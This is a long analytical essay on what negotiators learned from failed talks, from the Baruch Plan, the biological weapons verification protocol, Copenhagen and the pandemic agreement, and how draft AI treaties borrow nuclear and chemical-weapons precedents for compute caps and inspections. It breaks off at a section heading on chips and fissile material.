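Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. If Stalin's decision and American reluctance were each sufficient, removing either one would have left the deadlock in place, so we cannot infer from the outcome which mattered more. This helps explain why historians can agree on the events and still argue about the causes.

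They worked mainly from other historians' books, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and used some original documents. They warn that they have in effect a single observation, so they focus more on how officials formed beliefs and reacted to news during the episode than on how it ended. They also warn that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

In their judgement, better policymaking would not have saved international control. They list five distant counterfactuals that might have:

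- a Soviet Union content with junior status, perhaps after Stalin's death in late 1945
- fewer conflicts between the two powers in Europe and Asia
- equality in both nuclear and conventional forces
- leaders far more worried about an arms race
- a successful American attack on the Soviet bomb programme, or some other way of stopping it by force

Nearly all of these would have changed what the two governments wanted or could do, and none is a matter of negotiating technique. That supports the view that there was no bargaining range in 1946. But this conclusion depends on what Stalin would have refused, and the Soviet evidence is thin.

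Zaidi and Dafoe draw about ten lessons from the Baruch Plan, and other research supports some of them. They argue that any monitoring close enough to reassure the United States would have threatened Soviet security. Coe and Vaynman find the same dilemma in arms control generally. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that officials muddle through with poor information and short-term aims, which fits an older literature on how governments make policy.

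Other lessons rest on the Baruch Plan alone. One is that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and a crisis has discredited ordinary politics. The paper claims only that this can happen, so one example is enough. That example doesn't show how often it happens, and 1946 followed a world war and the destruction of two cities. The paper suggests that the nearest parallel is the earlier attempts to put aviation under international control.

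They also say that the support of realists, people who judge policy by national power, may be crucial. This is harder to establish from 1946. Baruch was a realist, and his support helped make weapons control official policy, but he also made the proposal less acceptable to Moscow. To know whether realists help overall, we would need cases in which idealists kept control of the text.

Zaidi and Dafoe's claim about domestic politics has the same limitation. In 1946 Congress was deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run America's atomic programme, and scientists who supported international control spent much of their time on that fight. Zaidi and Dafoe think the overlap between the two debates hardened party divisions over the UN plan. They may well be right, but their evidence is a single case.

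### What later negotiators kept

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to share nuclear materials for peaceful use. His proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature in 1968. Negotiators kept international inspections from the 1946 proposals but dropped most of the rest.

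| Proposed in 1946 | IAEA, 1957 | NPT, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| A UN authority owns the mines or the dangerous plants | Governments and companies own them | No change |
| International inspectors | Inspectors check materials and plants that governments place under safeguards | States without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material |
| No veto on punishment | The agency reports violations to the Security Council, where the veto applies | No change |
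| The United States gives up its bombs | No such duty | Five nuclear states keep their weapons and promise to negotiate on disarmament |

Eisenhower's proposal appears to follow a lesson he drew from the earlier attempt, and he came close to saying so. He told the UN General Assembly that states could start with small contributions of material, and so avoid the suspicion that came with any attempt to create a complete system of worldwide inspection.

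Changed interests explain much of the result, however. By the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was much more common than the consultants had believed, so an international authority could no longer realistically control every mine. The Soviet Union already had its own bombs, so it was pointless to plan to keep it from getting them. The Soviets first dismissed Eisenhower's proposal as propaganda but later joined the agency. The programme also had a drawback. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help and then built weapons.

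A similar statement about 1946 is harder to find from the negotiators of the NPT. Gromyko, who was Soviet foreign minister throughout the talks, certainly remembered the 1946 negotiations. But by the 1960s both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and that shared interest would explain the treaty whether or not anyone had reviewed the Baruch Plan.

### A ban without inspectors

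In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from one on chemical weapons, because talks on a joint ban were making no progress. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but negotiators reached agreement by leaving out inspections, as they had with the 1963 test ban. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

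The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors also uncovered a biological weapons programme in Iraq.

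In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study the scientific and technical side of verification. Over the next two years the experts assessed 21 measures, from satellite images to on-site sampling. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but some could help in combination. In 1994 the parties created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete text of about 200 pages in March 2001.

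The biological weapons protocol would have required governments to declare their main biodefence sites, vaccine factories and high-security laboratories. Officials from a new international organisation would have visited some of these sites routinely and asked about unclear declarations. A state could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or facility.

### The American rejection

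On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the text and that redrafting would not fix it. He argued that a method that had worked for other weapons would not work for biological ones.

His main objection was that the protocol would not help anyone catch a violator. A factory can switch the same fermenter from making a vaccine to making a weapon within a day. It also doesn't need a stockpile, because microbes multiply. If bacteria double every 30 minutes under ideal conditions, a millionth of a gram becomes a kilogram in 15 hours, after 30 doublings. A government could destroy its stock before a visit and grow more afterwards.

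Supporters replied that the protocol was meant to make cheating harder and riskier, not to provide proof. A violator would have to lie in its declarations, prepare its staff for visits and hide more of its work. The Soviet case gives some support to both sides. When British and American experts visited Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, they rightly became suspicious because they recognised equipment that made little sense for civilian research. But their hosts denied everything, and the visitors could not prove otherwise.

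Mahley also said that inspectors could expose commercial secrets and American defences against biological attack. The drafters had tried to address this with "managed access", which allowed a host to cover equipment, restrict sampling and keep visitors out of some rooms. American chemical companies already accepted similar inspections. But one strain of bacteria may contain a drug company's whole product, and a visitor could perhaps carry it away on a swab. A few weeks after Mahley spoke, *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Critics took this as a sign of what Washington wanted to hide, though a government that feared such bombs would also want to keep its work on defences secret.

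The United States also worried that other countries would use the protocol to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment. Developing countries had long complained that these controls kept them from getting technology for peaceful uses. The protocol's supporters answered that the text left each government free to refuse an export, but that freedom is less useful if the government must keep defending its refusals.

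The group worked by consensus, and the talks stopped. In December 2001 the United States asked the parties to end the group's mandate, and they had to suspend their review conference for a year.

Many accounts attribute the failure to the new Bush administration, which distrusted several treaties. Others point out that officials under President Clinton had also argued about the protocol for years and that American drug companies disliked routine visits. Some participants believed that Russia, China, Iran and others had serious objections of their own. The consensus rule makes this belief hard to check, because once one state has refused, the rest can praise a text without having to show that they would have signed it. We can therefore be confident that the American refusal was enough to stop the protocol in 2001, but much less confident that the protocol would have succeeded without that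 refusal.

### Why chemical weapons were different

Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, only two years before work on the protocol began, and gave it the verification system that the biological convention lacked. States declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague check them. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* puts the organisation's membership at 193 states.

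Chemical weapons were easier to inspect than biological weapons. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, and factories make most agents from a limited list of ingredients, so inspectors can compare quantities. American and Soviet leaders had also decided to destroy their large chemical stocks as the Cold War ended, and major chemical companies helped design the rules. Even so, for at least the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state used its most demanding tool, a short-notice inspection that the suspected state cannot refuse.

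The protocol's drafters borrowed heavily from the successful chemical weapons regime, including its declarations, permanent organisation and managed access. But they could not transfer its most important part, the ability to count the weapons. It might have helped to ask earlier which parts of that regime depended on measuring weapons in tonnes.

### The working group in 2026

After 2001 the parties met every year to exchange information but did not negotiate on verification. In 2022 their review conference created a working group to study seven topics, one of which was compliance and verification. The Secretary-General said the outcome offered "a glimmer of hope", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention’s Ninth Review Conference*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided, later said it had broken a 21-year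 deadlock.

The group held its ninth and next-to-last session in Geneva in August 2026. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, marked formally agreed text in green and informally agreed text in yellow. By the end, the two colours covered 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close the group is to success, because delegates have agreed to each passage only on the assumption that they will agree to the whole, so any state can still withdraw its approval.

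The remaining disputes also long predate the draft. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from CBW Events, the analyst Richard Guthrie calls sanctions and trade restrictions probably the hardest subject. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, while exporters want to decide for themselves whether to sell. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes transfer controls as deeply contested. Delegates disagree, too, about how far the consensus rule should apply to the bodies they are creating.

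By contrast, delegates quickly fixed a problem of wording. The English text from earlier conferences used "biannual", which can mean twice a year or every two years. The versions in the other five official languages were clear, so delegates corrected the English. Good drafting can resolve an ambiguity like this, but it has not resolved a disagreement over exports that has lasted for decades.

The draft would create another working group to discuss verification. Delegates agreed on most of the topics it might cover, after the United States had raised questions about the term "legally binding". Even a complete success would leave the parties discussing inspections that negotiators had written into a draft 25 years earlier. The more immediate gains would be two new bodies, one to give scientific advice and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful uses of biology.

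The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the review conference that will receive the report meets in 2027. Bencini warned in August that without agreement the process could "implode". Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might be better for future work. He thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice.

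### Learning from the two cases

The Ad Hoc Group is the clearest example of negotiators acting on an earlier failure. The 1972 treaty had no inspectors, and governments had seen a party cheat on it, so they spent six years writing a text that included inspectors. The talks still ended without agreement in 2001, when not every government would accept inspection.

The present working group may have drawn the opposite lesson, to build small institutions first and leave verification until later. Bencini has called the two new bodies a first step towards a stronger framework. But these bodies may be all that Washington, Moscow and Tehran will accept, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the order of work alone. Delegates' instructions or internal papers from 2022 that discussed the collapse of the protocol would be better evidence of learning.

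Democracies as well as dictatorships can reject inspection because they fear what foreign inspectors might learn, which is easy to miss when studying only the Baruch Plan. That fear was part of the reason Stalin's closed dictatorship resisted inspection under the plan, and part of the reason the United States, an open democracy, rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001. A delegation preparing a new inspection proposal should therefore ask what its own laboratories and companies would refuse to show before it asks the same of the other side.

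## Failed rounds followed by an agreement: climate and pandemic talks

Governments waited about 20 years before they returned to the question of inspections for biological weapons, and by then much else had changed. Climate negotiators met again a year after their 2009 Copenhagen conference failed and concluded a treaty in Paris in 2015. Health negotiators missed a deadline in May 2024 and reached a pandemic agreement a year later. In both cases, nearly the same states tried again in the same institution under much the same rules, so the two come closer than most to a before-and-after comparison.

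### How Copenhagen failed

Governments went to Copenhagen to agree on a successor to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for rich countries but not for developing ones. The protocol's targets ran out in 2012, and the United States had never ratified it. *The Runaway Summit* (Meilstrup, 2010) describes the conference from inside the Danish government, which held the presidency. Meilstrup interviewed ministers and officials, and worked for a think tank that had rallied business support for the talks.

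Delegates already had two official drafts, because developing countries wanted to extend the Kyoto Protocol while the United States wanted a single treaty that also covered China and India. The Danish prime minister's office wrote a third text and discussed it mostly with Western allies, while Denmark's climate minister, Connie Hedegaard, was trying to build trust in the official talks. Yvo de Boer, the UN's climate chief, said other governments wondered whether they were hearing from "Denmark no. 1 or Denmark no. 2".

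The prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, had chaired the 2002 summit at which the European Union agreed to admit ten new members, and Meilstrup writes that he based much of his climate strategy on that success. But the UN conference had 193 parties with far more varied interests, and many of the poorer ones distrusted any text that a rich host had drafted in private. Robert Jervis would probably have called this reliance on the 2002 summit overlearning. When Fogh Rasmussen left to lead NATO in April 2009, his successor, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, kept the strategy.

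On the second day of the conference, *The Guardian* published a leaked copy of the Danish text. It was an old version and contained only half of the proposal, so it seemed to abandon Kyoto. Some of the governments that protested had already seen it. The anger still did lasting damage, and de Boer later told his staff that the text had "destroyed two years of effort in one fell swoop".

Negotiators at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit had settled very little by the time more than a hundred heads of state and government were due to arrive and resolve what remained. On the last day, 26 leaders sat in a small room drafting the text themselves. China would not accept international checks on its emissions, and the United States would not cut its own by more than 17% from 2005 levels by 2020. That evening President Obama walked into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa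 and made a deal with them. He announced it to the press before most delegations had seen it.

Lars Løkke Rasmussen gave the full conference an hour to read the Copenhagen Accord. Several countries, including Sudan, Bolivia, Cuba and Venezuela, refused to adopt it. Because adoption required consensus, the conference only "took note" of the Accord. By mid-2010, however, 122 countries responsible for about 90% of the world's emissions had associated themselves with it.

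### What changed for Paris

| Copenhagen, 2009 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Governments argued over how to allocate cuts | Each government chose its own pledge, most of them before the conference |
| Leaders came at the end and bargained over an unfinished text | Leaders came on the first day and left the bargaining to ministers |
| The presidency showed its own text to selected governments | The presidency drafted from consultations with all of them |
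| Governments sought a binding treaty and got a political accord | A treaty made the procedures binding but not the size of the cuts |

The change in the leaders' role is the best-documented lesson. In his letter, De Boer blamed the presence of 130 leaders for paralysing decisions, according to BusinessGreen's *Presence of world leaders "paralysed" climate summit, UN letter claims*. *Copenhagen and the Consequences*, an article in the journal *Intereconomics*, explains that officials wasted much of the first week because they expected their leaders to rescue the talks. Herald K's *Climate deal a diplomatic coup for France* adds that ministers were afraid to decide anything just before their leaders arrived.

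Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, thought the leaders had also been badly briefed. According to the World Economic Forum's *How the world got a climate deal* (2015), he and the French therefore agreed that any leaders who came to Paris should come at the start. Government Executive's *Obama, World Leaders May Skip Key Part of Paris Climate Talks* (2015) reported this reason in September, two months before the conference opened, so the organisers did not invent it after the talks succeeded. The article also asked whether a deal might be less likely if leaders were absent at the end.

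The consultations also addressed a complaint about Copenhagen. *Mutual Recognition in Global Negotiations* (Walker, 2018) draws on 32 interviews, mostly with negotiators. One interviewee recalled that Laurence Tubiana, the chief French negotiator, had spent a year promising "no surprises" and no separate French text. Four French ambassadors visited more than 150 countries between them. The Irish Times' *Clinching Paris COP21 deal* reports that Laurent Fabius, the foreign minister and president of the conference, also asked his embassies for monthly reports on climate policy and opinion.

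Once the conference began, the French held short meetings with every delegation, mainly to listen. *How France Delivered COP21* (Tørstad, 2026) describes how the French circulated a new draft each morning and gave some of the drafting to countries that had obstructed earlier talks. Claudia Salerno of Venezuela, for example, had banged her nameplate on the desk at Copenhagen to be heard until her hand bled. In Paris, the French chose her to lead the drafting of the preamble.

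According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, Fabius told deputies a few days after the Paris conference that he had not been at Copenhagen but had drawn its lessons, and that he had spent the whole time exorcising its ghost. The French also studied a success, the 2010 conference in Cancún. Walker cites an analysis by the French foreign ministry that credits Mexico's handling of that conference as an inspiration. The classroom experiments on case comparison suggest that studying both was a sensible way to prepare, since the French could see the obstacle and a way around it.

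The Paris Agreement's central mechanism, national pledges, came largely unchanged from the failed Copenhagen conference. China, India and Brazil had announced their own targets before Copenhagen, and the Copenhagen Accord invited every country to report one. In 2013, two years before Paris, the parties asked all governments to prepare national contributions. A reviewer who had looked only for mistakes in 2010 might have rejected the pledges.

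The Paris Agreement's mixed legal force came mainly from an older failure. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol, but he never sent it to the Senate, which had already voted 95 to 0 against a treaty of that kind. Binding cuts in Paris would have needed the Senate's approval too. On the last afternoon, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" make economy-wide cuts, where they had expected "should". The organisers corrected the word as a typing error, which allowed the United States to join without a Senate vote. The agreement does oblige governments to submit a pledge every five years and to report on their progress. The French Foreign Ministry's *Récits de la COP21*, a draft review based on interviews with the French team, says the commitments bind through reputation, because everyone would see a violation.

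### Whether learning produced the Paris Agreement

For the timing of the leaders' visit and the consultations, the organisers met the first two conditions for an applied lesson by drawing a lesson from Copenhagen and acting on it. The third condition is harder to establish because much else changed between 2009 and 2015.

The most important change was probably in relations between Washington and Beijing. In November 2014 Obama and Xi Jinping announced their targets together. The United States would cut emissions by 26% to 28% from 2005 levels by 2025, and China's would peak around 2030. Five years earlier the two governments could agree on little of substance. EPIC's *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement*, a University of Chicago page on a book by the American negotiator Todd Stern, says this deal "paved the way" for Paris. Stern helped make the deal, so he has reason to rate it highly, but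 Walker, who writes about the French presidency, also calls the two countries' convergence a necessary condition.

The bilateral deal may itself have been a response to Copenhagen. After quarrelling in front of a hundred leaders, the two governments might well have decided to settle their differences privately. But they also had new reasons to agree. China was worried about smog in its cities, and Obama, in his second term, could offer emissions cuts through regulations that did not need Congress's approval.

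The economic explanations are weaker. In *Why Paris will be different to Copenhagen*, written before the Paris conference, Lilleholt (2015) blamed the failure of 2009 on the financial crisis and national interests. He was Denmark's energy minister, so he had reason to look for causes other than his own country's presidency of the talks. Meilstrup thinks the crisis partly helped the talks, since politicians came to see clean energy as a way to create jobs. Walker adds that the price of renewable energy later fell dramatically and unexpectedly, which made pledges cheaper to offer. The lower price would explain larger pledges, but not why nobody blocked the text.

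Some people think governments reached agreement in Paris because they lowered their ambition. To see how that could work, suppose the world needs 100 units of emissions cuts, and three countries are willing to make 30, 25 and 20. They can't agree on how to divide 100, because together they will accept only 75. If each country sets its own number instead, they can agree at once, but the world is 25 units short. The parties to the Paris Agreement dealt with the shortfall by promising to make stronger pledges every five years. The agreement was certainly less ambitious than the treaty Denmark had wanted, but it was not less ambitious than the Copenhagen Accord, under which pledges pointed to about 3°C of warming. Governments in Paris also adopted a stricter goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

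The conference in Cancún, a year after Copenhagen, gives the best chance to isolate the effect of process. Walker notes that the parties adopted agreements there that were very similar in substance to the Copenhagen Accord. Little had changed in the world, but the Mexican hosts had treated delegates much better. This is good evidence that process mattered, though it was not the only difference. By then most countries had already associated themselves with the accord, and many feared that a second collapse would end the UN talks altogether. Bolivia still objected at Cancún, and the Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, declared a consensus anyway. Mexico may have succeeded partly because only one country was still angry enough to object, which allowed Espinosa to overrule it.

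Courtesy can matter a lot under a consensus rule because any state can block a text. If each of 193 states independently has a 1% chance of being offended enough to do so, the chance that none of them blocks it is about 14% (0.99^193). If better treatment reduces each state's risk to 0.1%, that chance rises to about 82%. These figures are rough, since real delegations influence each other. But a presidency that makes each small state slightly less resentful can greatly improve the odds of agreement on the last night, provided the large states have already agreed on something.

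Tørstad's claim that the root cause of Copenhagen's failure was "procedural, not substantive" seems too strong. Bad procedure explains why the conference only took note of the accord, but the leaders had so little to put before the conference because the United States and China were in dispute. Tørstad himself advises future hosts to get the major powers aligned before the conference begins, which is mostly a matter of substance.

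The evidence on procedure may also be biased by hindsight. Walker's interviewees knew that Copenhagen had failed and Paris had succeeded, and people tend to remember a successful meeting as a fair one. During the last days in Paris, the French moved the talks behind closed doors, much as the Danes had done, and nobody complained. Walker suggests that delegates accepted this because the French had spent months listening. They may also have accepted it because they liked the text better than Copenhagen's. Interviews held in 2015, before the result was known, would have helped to separate these explanations.

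Even without learning, a second attempt sometimes succeeds. If every round has a 40% chance of success, four in ten failures will be followed by an agreement, and officials will credit each agreement to what they changed. By contrast, members of the World Trade Organization never finished the round of talks they began in 2001. The talks collapsed at Cancún in 2003 and, after several more attempts, again in Geneva in 2008, even though the members had the same institution, many of the same people and plenty of earlier failures to study.

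The most defensible conclusion is that changed interests and national pledges created a range of possible deals, while the lessons from Copenhagen made it much less likely that the conference would end without one. In UNFCCC's *Laurent Fabius´Reflections on the Paris Conference and implications for 2016* (2016), Fabius also gave a mixed account, crediting years of earlier negotiation, French diplomacy and "strong political will", the last of which no presidency can supply.

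### The Paris Agreement in 2026

President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined it in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The same month, he announced that the country would also leave the 1992 convention under which the agreement was made.

The agreement's mixed legal force let Obama join without the Senate, but a Senate vote might not have prevented these exits. Presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Requiring a Senate vote might have made rejoining much harder, whereas Biden only had to send a letter and wait 30 days.

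Compliance is hard to judge because a government that misses its own target breaks no legal obligation. The compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Governments do have a duty to submit new pledges on time, but most missed the February 2025 deadline, though many submitted later that year.

The Paris Agreement is falling short of its aim. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, or between 2.3°C and 2.5°C if countries fully met their pledges. At the time of the Paris talks, it had projected 3°C to 3.5°C. Some of the improvement may be due to the treaty and some to cheap solar panels, which governments and companies would have bought anyway. Negotiators who have learned how to reach an agreement may therefore still not know how to make one that achieves its aim.

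### The pandemic agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating a pandemic agreement in early 2022, after poorer countries had waited months for Covid-19 vaccines that richer ones had bought in advance. They were due to finish by the World Health Assembly in May 2024 but had not agreed on a text, so the assembly gave them up to another year.

The hardest dispute was over what countries should receive for sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. Scientists elsewhere need these quickly to develop tests and vaccines, and the country that finds a virus wants a guaranteed share of those products in return. WHO's members had already negotiated one such exchange, for pandemic influenza. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it could not afford the vaccines that companies might make from them, and four years later governments agreed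 on a scheme in which manufacturers sign contracts with WHO promising some of their products.

In the extra year, the negotiators agreed on the principle of pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) for other diseases and left the details to an annex. Participating manufacturers are to offer WHO a fifth of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it free. The negotiators also softened a passage on transferring technology to poorer countries to require mutually agreed terms. They finished the main text in April 2025, and the assembly adopted it on 20 May. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour and none against, with 11 abstaining.

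It is hard to say how much of this came from studying the failure of 2024. Officials often talk about lessons, but usually lessons about the disease. In a WHO statement carried by Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus described the agreement as part of the response to lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic. Lessons about a pandemic might change what a government wants from a treaty, but they are not lessons about how to chair the next round of talks.

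The interests represented in the talks also changed. President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and American negotiators stopped taking part. The talks no longer included the government of the largest pharmaceutical market, which had been wary of obligations on its companies. The remaining governments may also have wanted to show that they could agree without the United States. Both effects could have made agreement easier even if nobody had reviewed why the talks missed their deadline.

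### The unfinished annex

The assembly expected the PABS annex by May 2026, but it was not ready, and the members gave themselves another year. They met in July and again failed to agree. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes the main disagreement. Richer countries want researchers to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Poorer countries object that nobody could then tell which company had used a sequence, so the company could not be held to a promise of vaccines. Defenders of open access answer that registration and contracts would slow research when speed matters most.

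In September, delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases would belong to the system. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) described the mood as calm, and some delegations said there was no reason to rush. The report was written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands. After a ninth round of talks in November, the members reaffirmed that they would finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

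Negotiators have long postponed hard issues. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions, and the biological weapons ban left out inspections. Both treaties took effect, but the gaps remained for decades. The parties to the Paris Agreement also postponed some difficult rules, including those on trading emissions cuts between countries. They did not settle the trading rules until 2021, but the agreement had been in force since 2016, so their other work could go ahead.

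The pandemic agreement differs from all of these because governments cannot sign it until they have adopted the annex. It then takes effect only once 60 of them have ratified it. Poorer countries have a good reason to insist on this order. If the agreement had taken effect without the annex, they might have accepted duties to watch for outbreaks while negotiations over the promised vaccines continued indefinitely. The order preserves their bargaining power, but it also means that the agreement adopted in May 2025 has so far created no legal obligations.

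Whether the postponement was wise depends mostly on whether the annex will become easier to agree on. Technical work could help, since a laboratory network or a database that recorded its users without delaying them might satisfy both sides, and the members have asked for papers on both subjects. But delay could also make agreement harder. Governments were more willing to accept burdens when they clearly remembered the shortages of 2021, and delegates who see no reason to rush in 2026 may feel even less urgency in 2027.

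For now, the negotiators seem to have postponed the failure more than learned from it. They did save the parts they had agreed on, which might otherwise have been lost when the extra year ran out. But the dispute over guaranteed benefits has remained central since before May 2024. A delegation that wants to leave the inspection of data centres to an annex of an AI agreement would need to decide at the outset whether the rest of the agreement can take effect without that annex.

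## What proposals for AI treaties take from earlier agreements

Researchers have drafted detailed agreements to limit AI, and they usually justify a clause by citing an earlier treaty. The drafts therefore show which lessons people draw before talks begin. No government has adopted any of the drafts as a negotiating text, so these lessons have not yet been applied.

### The nuclear analogy

Most of the precedents are nuclear. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases, preprints and the web and found 43 works that study nuclear history or strategy in order to advise on AI. Some deal with the first years of atomic energy and others with deterrence, international institutions or the safety rules for power stations.

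Critics say nuclear weapons and AI are too different for the analogy. Nuclear weapons are one class of weapon, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, governments disagree about the risks, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Hatz replies that many of the 43 works use the analogy in ways that don't require close similarity. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, work out which nuclear institutions would fail if copied, or cite the bold plans of 1946 to make equally bold plans for AI seem worth discussing.

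This is a reasonable defence, but Hatz chose the literature in a way that favours it. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations, so an article that only concluded that nuclear history offers few lessons would probably not have qualified.

The same events can support different advice. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Hatz reports that Katja Grace found that his campaign had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord stresses that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project anyway, and concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that a secret lead will leave time for it later. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy also harmed the government's deliberations. All three views may be right, but an official who already has a view on secrecy could find support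 for it among them.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defends nuclear arms control as an analogy for military AI. It argues that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building ways to check on each other, and that AI researchers already have intuitions about it. Familiarity is a good reason to use nuclear history when explaining a proposal, but it does not make the proposal more likely to work.

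### What to limit

The most complete draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban anyone from training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The ban would prevent developers from retraining some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

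The proposals cite precedents in notes after their treaty articles. They use these precedents to show that governments can do something similar, but don't claim that it would therefore work for AI.

For the cap, they cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the 1922 naval treaty and 1991 START treaty, which both set limits below what the parties already had. These are fair examples of states agreeing on a numerical limit. But the 1974 treaty did not enter into force until 1990, largely because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough, and agreeing on how to measure them took much longer than agreeing on the limit.

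A treaty's numerical limit also has to keep restricting the same thing over time. An explosion of 150 kilotons did the same damage in 1990 as in 1974, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 (3⁵) in five years, and a model trained at the cap of 10²⁴ calculations could match one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today.

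The MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods, because its cap loses its value if that research continues. The head of a technical body can lower the cap at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing approve it. The research restriction has weaker precedents than the cap that depends on it. They include a 1946 American law that made most information about nuclear weapons secret by default, American secrecy orders on patents, and the voluntary limits on genetic engineering that scientists accepted after the 1975 Asilomar conference. None of these required rival governments to check on each other's scientists.

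### How to verify

In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues listed ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or secret data centres. They grouped these by how much cooperation each needs from the suspected state. Satellites need none, inspectors need permission to enter, and monitoring devices inside chips need rules about how companies build them. They also gave past examples of each method and ways a state might evade it.

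The MIRI draft combines nearly all of these. Owners would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared site under continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents: the IAEA's use of about 1,400 surveillance cameras, and the INF treaty, under which inspectors stood outside missile factories and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles as they left. They admit that the INF method would not be enough for a data centre. Inspectors outside could measure electricity, heat and network traffic, but these give only clues about what the chips are calculating.

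Fujimoto and Benz explain the difficulty with another case from the INF treaty. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, and both governments could accept the result as a physical fact. AI inspectors have no comparable measurement that would show in advance whether a model is dangerous. The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem by measuring how much computing went into a model instead of judging what the model can do.

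The MIRI draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country at sites the government has not declared. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they changed the most important rule. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it, whereas the draft requires its own executive council to approve each inspection by consensus. That council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. States left even the convention's stronger version unused for decades, so inspections that the suspected country can veto seem unlikely to deter much.

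Scher and colleagues have a partial answer, since both governments would also rely on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, whom other parties would offer asylum. They wrote whistleblower protections into the draft after noticing that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor IAEA safeguards protect informants from their own governments.

### Chips compared with fissile material

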